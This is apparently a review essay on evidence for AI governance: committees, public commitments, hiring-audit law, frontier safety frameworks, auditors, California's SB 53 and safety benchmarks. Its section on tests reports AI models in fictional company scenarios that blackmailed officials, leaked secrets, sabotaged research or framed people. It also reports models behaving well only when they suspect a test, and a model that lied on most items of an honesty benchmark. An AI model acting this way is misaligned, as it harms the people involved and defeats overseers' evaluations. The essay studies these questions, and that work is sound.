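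Interviews are weak evidence about harm because staff rarely see it. An ethics worker who persuades a team to drop a feature never meets the people it would have hurt. If the team ignores the worker's advice, the worker may see no harm for years, either because the advice was wrong or because the victims don't know an AI system was involved.

Internal incident reports can be incomplete. In a talk he and Rae gave to Australian inspectors, Provan recounted that field staff at one company told him they would "only ever report things that we can't hide". They expected managers to judge them for breaking a rule, so they reported broken equipment that engineers would find anyway and kept quiet about the rest. The interviews revealed that the company's incident count was unreliable, but they couldn't supply the correct count.

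### Committees and governance platforms

AI committees seem to be spreading. Deng and colleagues report that companies often create a steering committee or oversight board drawn from several departments as they formalize their policies. Boards that review particular AI systems, modeled on the university boards that approve research on human subjects, are still relatively rare. Those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a firm place in the development process.

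The review's findings concern practices and obstacles. It doesn't estimate what share of companies has a committee, and it doesn't report incident rates, so it can't show whether a company has fewer AI incidents after forming one.

The evidence on who makes decisions is more discouraging. Many studies describe leaders who push back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Even managers responsible for this work often assign new staff to product development instead. A committee in such a company can offer advice, but the product's leaders still decide. Deng and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance, citing Edelman's research on employment law. They recommend that regulators ask companies to show how they acted on the risks they identified. Such evidence would be more informative than a list of committee members, though a company could still report only its easiest fixes.

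The tools in the review are mainly free toolkits for testing or explaining models, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. Vendors also sell AI governance platforms, which typically keep an inventory of a company's AI systems and record who approved each one. A vendor's figures on customers and registered systems are claims about sales and use, and don't measure harm. A fair comparison of its customers with other companies would have to include customers who canceled.

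A platform could plausibly help by revealing an AI system that nobody was looking after. A company that buys one can check for this benefit without waiting for an incident, by counting the systems it restricted or shut down because they turned up in the inventory. If there are none after a year, the company either already had its systems under control or isn't using the inventory it bought.

### Developers who saw documentation as a "money pit"

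*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes what happened when developers at a small AI startup worked directly with the European Union's AI Act. The startup makes software that supports training and work in industrial settings. In November 2025, eight of its staff spent 90 minutes on 14 of the Act's requirements. They proposed a way to meet each one, then agreed on how much effort it would take and how much impact it would have.

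They rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, which placed them in the part of the chart labeled "Money Pit". They rated automatic logging of the AI system's actions much higher, because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete and logs let engineers trace what had happened. The startup set up a free monitoring tool that served both the engineers' needs and the legal requirements. Telling users that they were dealing with an AI system also scored well, and the product already did this.

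The developers favored requirements that helped users or themselves over those that seemed to help only auditors. They already looked for risks when they tested and debugged the software, so a formal process seemed to them like a slower repeat of the same work.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos reply that such requirements may still be necessary, because outsiders can't oversee a self-interested organization without evidence. The developers rated the benefits they could see in their own work. In Burnat and Davidson's model, documents reduce harm because a vendor that fears being caught takes more care, and developers would have little reason to count that as a benefit. Formal risk management is also meant to catch problems that daily debugging misses. However, documents that developers write grudgingly may be inaccurate, which would make them poor evidence for outsiders too.

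Unclear law probably explains some of the low ratings. The startup used other companies' models and couldn't tell which rules on training data applied to it. The EU had also promised small companies a simpler documentation template but hadn't published it 18 months after the act became law.

Before the workshop, the startup already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI, but its AI governance existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. One action planned afterward was to tell the team building the product about the company's certified risk-management process.

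That account is credible partly because Jarvers was the governance officer and had little reason to invent it. Participants' statements that they had come to see governance as more useful are less reliable, because they were talking to a colleague who had organized the workshop. Seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. The researchers tracked the follow-up work for only eight weeks, and they measured no change in harm. The company's products also fall outside the act's high-risk categories, where formal risk management would probably be more valuable.

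### A simulated test of a risk framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which many companies know but fewer seem to use seriously. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.5, instead of real employees to test whether people in different jobs at a lender could use the framework to deal with a problem. The model played a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the person who runs the AI system.

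Each role faced three problems: a poorly justified loan refusal, signs of discrimination, and staff who relied on the AI more than the lender intended. The problems arose in either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a "copilot", a language model that helps employees assess loans. Five runs of each combination of role, problem and system gave 120 responses, which a language model graded.

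All 120 responses turned the framework into sensible activities for the role. Only 57 earned full marks for "governance value", which required the activity to reach someone who could act on it and to improve the organization's control of the system. Only 22 also described a plausible way to make harm less likely or less severe.

| System | Responses | Governance value | Plausible risk reduction |
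|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-scoring model | 60 | 27 | 17 |
| Copilot for loan staff | 60 | 30 | 5 |

All 30 responses from the top executive had governance value, compared with 18 from the line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the person running the system. The people closest to the AI could see a problem but could rarely get anyone to act on it.

Much of this result follows from the scoring. A response could earn full marks for governance value only if it connected the work to someone with authority, which gave executives an advantage. Simons and Broniatowski say the result doesn't mean executives reasoned better. A response could count as reducing risk only if it had already shown governance value, so the figure, which fell from 57 to 22, could not have risen. One language model wrote the responses and another judged them, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how often the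 framework works in real companies.

The difference between the two systems is more interesting, because the scoring didn't guarantee it. A loan-scoring model has thresholds and error rates that a lender can monitor and adjust. A copilot influences which facts employees notice and how they justify a decision, so employees can stop thinking for themselves even when its output is accurate. None of the 20 responses about overreliance on the copilot described a convincing way to reduce the risk. Real lenders might do better, since they could watch employees at work and change the job, but somebody would need the authority to do that even if it slowed loan decisions.

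## AI companies' public promises compared with their conduct

Researchers need a company's permission to interview its staff or watch them work, but anyone can read what it publishes. Several teams have used public documents to check whether companies keep their promises about AI. The teams usually split a promise into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect employees who might steal a model. They then search the company's website, reports and system cards, and award a point for each question where they find good enough evidence that the answer is yes.

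The resulting score depends on disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guards its models well gets no point if it publishes nothing about it, and a company with a feeble program may get one by publishing a page about it. Suppose half of all companies do a certain kind of safety work properly, and that 60% of those companies and 30% of the others publish enough to earn the point. Then 67% of the companies with the point do the work properly, compared with 36% of those without it. The point is useful evidence, but a customer who took it as proof that a company does the work properly would be wrong about a third of the time.

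### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, for example, to look for dangerous abilities in their models, to report publicly on what the models can do, and to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024.

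The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 4 points (13%).

Some points were much easier to earn than others. The companies averaged 92% on a commitment to mark audio and images as AI-generated, partly because companies that made no audio or images got full credit. Every company also earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to the same US government consortium. A company that made no audio or images and did nothing except join the consortium would apparently have scored five points, one more than Apple.

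Few companies earned the points that required more than membership or a published description. Only Google and Inflection could show that they empowered their trust and safety teams, for instance by making the teams' assessments part of the pre-launch process. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a government institute access to their models for risk assessments.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, either 17% or 23%, because the paper's text gives the data company Palantir no points for this commitment while one of its tables gives it all three. These low scores are also the hardest to interpret, because describing defenses in detail may help a thief. However, each of the three points went to at least one company, so some disclosure seems possible.

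Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the scores before discussing the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scoring involved a good deal of judgment, mainly because nobody had defined what counts as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy". The one-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic therefore means very little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large for differences in judgment to explain.

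Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. To find out whether signing mattered, researchers would need scores from before July 2023, and ideally scores for similar companies that never signed.

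### New York City's hiring law

Making a promise compulsory doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for employers: commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results online, and notify candidates about the tool.

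The audit must report an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The employer has to publish this number, but the law sets no minimum and doesn't require anyone to fix the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audit reports and notices required by the law, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The rate of compliance with the duty to post an audit could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 employers used a covered tool, to 100%, if only those 18 did. Neither the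 investigators nor a job applicant could tell where in that range the true rate falls.

This freedom probably also means that the published audits make the tools look better than they are, because an employer that gets an embarrassing result has a reason to conclude that its tool falls outside the law. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every published audit and found only 44 reports by early November 2024, about 16 months after enforcement began.

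City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying with the law. The state comptroller's auditors examined the same companies under the same law and identified at least 17 potential violations, as they reported in December 2025. The difference suggests that an official finding of compliance may depend more on how thoroughly officials looked than on what the companies did.

Even when an employer posts its audit, it may not help applicants much. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two reports with the same impact ratio might therefore be based on very different evidence and methods. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a study of job seekers, concludes that they can't be expected to find or use the notices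 and audits, although the law was supposed to work by informing them.

### AI risks that large companies acknowledge

Outside New York's hiring rules, most large companies can decide what to say about AI risk. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. It checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, such as discrimination, fraud or loss of privacy.

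Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Most of those 32 must have used AI, since 96 of the top 100 used it in their operations or products. They may consider the risks too small to mention.

Many companies reported measures against AI risk without explaining which risks they addressed. In the top 100, 71 companies reported at least one measure but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any risk. Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each measure to a risk, but companies rarely gave enough detail. For example, an investor could learn that a bank has "responsible AI controls" and still not know whether they are meant to stop fraud, discrimination or wrong answers.

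The risks that experts consider most severe were no more likely to appear in company documents than milder ones. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its designers' or users' goals. The sample covered only companies listed on a stock exchange, so it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that scored highest on the 2023 commitments.

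The researchers acknowledge that their results, like any score based on disclosure, miss what companies don't disclose. They emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents. Of the 173 that received the message, 16 replied, so the study probably misses some documents.

Disclosure can change conduct under the right conditions. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study of British companies that had to start publishing their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Investors could compare the emissions figures from year to year, which they can't do with a sentence acknowledging that AI may discriminate. For a company that uses AI agents, the closest equivalent to an emissions figure might be the number of unauthorized actions the agents took that year.

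### What frontier safety frameworks require

The developers of the most advanced models make more detailed promises in their frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR is a research organization that proposed the idea in 2023, so it has some stake in the frameworks' success. A typical framework works like this:

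1. The company defines a threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon.
2. It tests its models to see whether they are close to the threshold.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the release or stops developing the model.

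The frameworks differ in how many of these parts they contain.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
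| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All 12 companies promise safeguards, but three of them don't say what would make them hold back a release. These counts also don't measure how demanding each promise is. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model with "High" capability can't be released until its risks are "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

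### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an accusation about the release from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The group says the High classification required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment.

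OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's system card that it was "activating associated safeguards", but according to Gallagher, it acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without help. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for this ability. Two outside writers on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, examined the wording and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

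OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule and worded its policy badly, as companies sometimes do. But the narrower rule has a serious weakness, because safeguards that apply only after a company detects an ability may never apply if the company can't test for that ability reliably. OpenAI was more careful about cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The same approach to autonomy would have meant applying the safeguards until a test could rule the ability out.

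The dispute shows that nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release. It doesn't show that the release harmed anyone, or that the additional safeguards would have made the model safer. The published documents were still useful. Without them, the Midas Project couldn't have compared the promise in the framework with page 29 of the system card.

### Google, xAI and Anthropic

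The same month, Google faced a dispute over whether it had retested a model after improving it. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the ones for Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that newer model. If Google did run the additional tests, it kept its promise to test, and its only failure was not showing that it had done so.

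The case against xAI is simpler because its rule set a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that lying is, if anything, more dangerous in an AI agent that acts on its own.

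A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. With about 1,000 test questions, the margin of error would be roughly 3 percentage points, so the model's true rate could have been above the limit. Numerical limits make violations easy to spot, but they also give a company a reason to stop improving once it is just inside them.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to upgrade its protections when a model crossed a capability threshold, and METR lists Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting both release and development. In May 2025, shortly before a new model required a higher standard of security, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered the risk from some employees who could get access to the systems that process model weights. In February 2026 the company released version 3.0, which according to Gallagher dropped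 the central promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

The new version of Anthropic's safety policy makes a narrower promise than the old one. *TIME* reported that the company would delay development if its leaders both believed it was ahead in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also commits Anthropic to more disclosure through regular public reports on risk, with outside review of some of them.

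Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very expensive slowdown. He didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His explanation is convenient for a company that wants to drop an expensive promise, but if it is right, making a threshold's consequences harsher also makes a company's own tests less trustworthy. The obvious remedy is to have somebody else run the tests.

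Competition is the other explanation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Two outside analysts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Their prediction deserves some credit because they made it 19 months before Anthropic changed its promise.

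### The charge of safety-washing

Critics sometimes describe such episodes as safety-washing. *Beware safety-washing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines this as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company makes safety a big priority. The word comes from "greenwashing", a term for exaggerated environmental claims. The essay's examples include choosing whatever approach to safety is most convenient and building a safety team that features in publicity but has little power.

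Safety-washing is narrower than decoupling, because a company that admits its practice falls short of its policy isn't misleading anyone. The term fits Anthropic's dropped promise to pause poorly, because Anthropic announced the change. It fits better where a company's summary is rosier than the details, as the Midas Project believes happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. But a company can also mislead people by accident, and it is rarely possible to tell from the public record whether it did so deliberately.

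The essay is more useful on the resulting harm. People may go to work for a dangerous company because they think it is careful, and a company that already has a good reputation for safety has less reason to spend money earning one. Both effects are plausible, but the essay gives no measurements of either. Critics who use the term too freely could also do harm, because a company that expects the accusation whatever it publishes may publish less.

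### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company's controls should monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls operate as intended, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work. An independent board committee should oversee all of this and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

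These are demands for results, so a company whose controls fail hasn't met them, however many people it has appointed. But the accord gave no dates, and judging by Stan's list, the deadlines that the companies agreed with the White House in December are much easier to meet.

| Promise | Deadline | What would be enough to meet it | What would show results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Appointing the team | Faults that the team found and the company repaired |
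| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Signing a contract | The auditor's tests of whether the controls stop a staged failure |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | Publishing a document | Working controls on the dates in the roadmap |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | January 31, 2027 | Adopting a document | Tests of the models against the standards |
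| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | January 31, 2027 | Trying to hold a meeting | Releases that the committee delayed or changed |

A company could meet the first two deadlines through appointments alone and the next two with documents. It could satisfy the last even if the committee never met, because the promise is only to "aim" for a meeting. Every company could therefore meet all five deadlines without making any model safer. The deadlines still matter, because a company has to hire an auditor before the auditor can test anything, but there is reason to withhold credit until the auditors report.

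The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the administration announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The administration's AI task force has since told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The task force can publicly criticize companies that ignore it, which may matter to those that want government contracts.

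### The case for the accord

The strongest argument for the accord is that the realistic alternative was probably no federal action. Congress was deadlocked on AI legislation, and Trump opposed it. The accord, by contrast, was a two-page document that six companies could sign in an afternoon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the agreement was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The accord also states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

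A joint promise also addresses Kaplan's complaint that one company can't hold back while its competitors race ahead. If all six pay for auditors and board reviews, none gives the other five an advantage by doing so. The promise offers no such protection against competitors that didn't sign, including Chinese developers.

The accord is an important improvement on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues consider this the commitments' main design flaw. The accord at least requires people outside the engineering teams to check the work, and its dated promises make it easier to notice when a company misses one. This could help if promises sometimes turn into practice, as the research on aspirational talk suggests.

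Trump defended self-policing by arguing that the models' complexity makes them hard for outsiders to "get into." That is a reasonable argument for relying on the developers' expertise, but it is also a reason not to expect much from the external auditors, who are outsiders too.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord calls for an independent auditor without defining independence. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope narrow enough to leave out the worst risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

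Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, and would gain if accreditation became the norm. Stronger evidence for the argument about conflicts of interest comes from Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly once the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them. But disclosure and accreditation would still let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that caused less honest reporting in Gujarat.

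Access is just as difficult. A few weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked several experts about this proposal. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, said that auditors given a million documents can do no more than auditors given none, because they mainly need access to people.

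But auditors who work among the staff may come to like them. Chiodo worries about the effect of Friday drinks, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the setup a recipe for "cultural capture", in which auditors gradually adopt the company's point of view. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could also remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from a published report, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence these decisions.

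These objections conflict, since more contact with staff gives auditors both better information and more reason to be lenient. Rotating the auditors, so that nobody stays long enough to make close friends, could limit the leniency while keeping some of the better information. Having a second team repeat part of the work, as in Gujarat, would also help, but the accord doesn't require either measure.

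Other critics think better auditors wouldn't be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only regulation, legal liability and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks. The economic models partly support his point about liability. His claim that nothing else can reduce the risks goes further than the evidence, since audits reduced pollution in Gujarat, although the regulator there could also punish the worst offenders.

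### California's SB 53

In 2025, California turned some of these promises into legal duties with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which applies to large developers of frontier models. The clause METR quotes requires each developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which doesn't publish the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar rules.

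The main difference from the accord is that the law requires companies to comply with their published frameworks. California's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI broke this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Under the accord, the same disagreement would have no legal consequences.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher points out that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in yearly revenue, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to stop a company from releasing a valuable model. A court's finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it far more by driving away customers and damaging its reputation, but no one can say how much until it happens.

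The law's other weakness is that companies write the frameworks they have to follow. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy it. By Gallagher's account, this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed *Responsible Scaling Policy* stayed voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance framework would probably find no violations, because it commits Anthropic to so little. The economic model of proxy compliance predicts a similar result, except that in the model someone other than the company sets the minimum.

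Gallagher would have an independent body write the standards, much as a private board overseen by a federal regulator writes American accounting rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the law's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best safeguards. He is probably right about legislators, but an expert body could revise its rules every few months, so the speed of change is a weaker argument against Gallagher's proposal.

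California could also make a smaller change to SB 53, which already requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state could require the company to name any of its current models that would have failed the old version. A company that had improved its rules because of something it learned could answer easily, but one that had lowered its standards to release a particular model would have to identify that model.

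## Tests of whether AI safeguards work

Disputes about what a company promised can last for months, so an outsider might prefer to test its safeguards directly. AI safeguards are easier to test than most safety measures because researchers can give a model the same thousand requests with and without a safeguard, which rules out differences in management as an explanation for the result. Nobody can rerun a bank's last year without its safety committee to see what would have changed. The main doubt about the AI tests is whether their scores track the harm people care about.

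### Training on the test

Aengus Lynch and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI models placed in fictional companies, with access to email and a conflict over their goals, sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these models had scored well on ordinary safety tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behavior from its Claude models.

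The researchers' test gave a model opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 took them 22% of the time. They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples in which an AI behaved well, then later tried other kinds of examples. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

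| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior and good reasons for it | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with good reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on this test. But Anthropic also ran automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior in the audits, while the model trained to give advice did best overall.

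In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model helps them think it through. These examples barely resemble the test, so the improvement had to come from something more general than familiarity with it. The improvement also depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

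A test score can improve much more than the behavior it is meant to measure. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of dilemmas, whether or not they resemble the test, and 5% of the dilemmas it will meet resemble the test. Training cuts misbehavior to 1% in the dilemmas that resemble the test and changes nothing else. Misbehavior on the test falls by 95%, but the model still misbehaves in 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 19% of the dilemmas it meets. The developer may even be worse off, because the test no longer reveals the general problem.

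Anthropic's released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. In another set of tests, *AM-Bench* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 7% of the time, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, did so 0.2% of the time. These models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence about the effect of the training.

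Anthropic studied its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations the audits don't cover. A model may also behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

### Benchmarks that tracked capability

Most published safety scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether such scores measured anything besides a model's general ability. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend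 to look less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests even when users try to get around its safeguards | −31% |
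| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology questions | It lacks knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −88% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a developer could raise its TruthfulQA score simply by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. The model would repeat fewer misconceptions, but not because of any safety work. By the definition of risk reduction used for committees and certificates, the safety team deserves no credit for that part of the improvement.

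A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability. The scoring rule can also affect the correlation more than the subject being tested does. Ren and colleagues compared two standard measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found that one had a 96% correlation with accuracy and the other 20%.

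### Later audits of benchmarks

The models in that study are now old, and more recent tests examine AI agents, which can use tools and act on their own. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. How closely safety scores were linked to capability depended on the measure. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. A measure of overall accuracy on this task correlated at 0.71 with scores on a standard knowledge test, but the share of safe records labeled correctly correlated at only 0.16.

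R-Judge's headline score has a more basic flaw. It uses a formula called F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If u is the share of records that are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe scores:

F1 = 2u / (1 + u)

In R-Judge, u is 0.527, so this useless program scores 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models with usable results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

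The benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it recognized only 4% of the safe records as safe, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may look safe partly because it is incompetent. The two benchmarks measure different things, so both can be valid, but a customer can't substitute one for the other. AgentHarm agreed well with a jailbreak test that also measures compliance with harmful requests.

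Benchmarks on the same subject can give different results because they grade answers differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks of harmful answers and graded the answers to each one's questions with all five scoring methods. On one benchmark's questions, its own method rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while another benchmark's method rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the scoring method generally moved results more than changing the questions, but this finding is tentative because it comes from only 13 models.

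The choice made little difference to how the safest and least safe models ranked. It mattered most in the middle of the ranking, where one model moved nine places depending on the combination. A buyer can probably use a benchmark to identify a model with no safeguards, but not to choose between two ordinary ones.

Combining several scores into one index doesn't clearly help. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how reliably such an index would rank models if the tests or the surrounding software changed. The plausible values ranged from useless to very good, so the data gave no basis for using the index in release decisions.

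Most benchmarks are also a long way from measuring risk in an engineer's sense, which depends on how often harm happens and how bad it is. Of the 210 that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 79% relied mainly on a pass rate and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Yu and colleagues suggest at least adjusting for how often people make each kind of request:

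estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests of that kind

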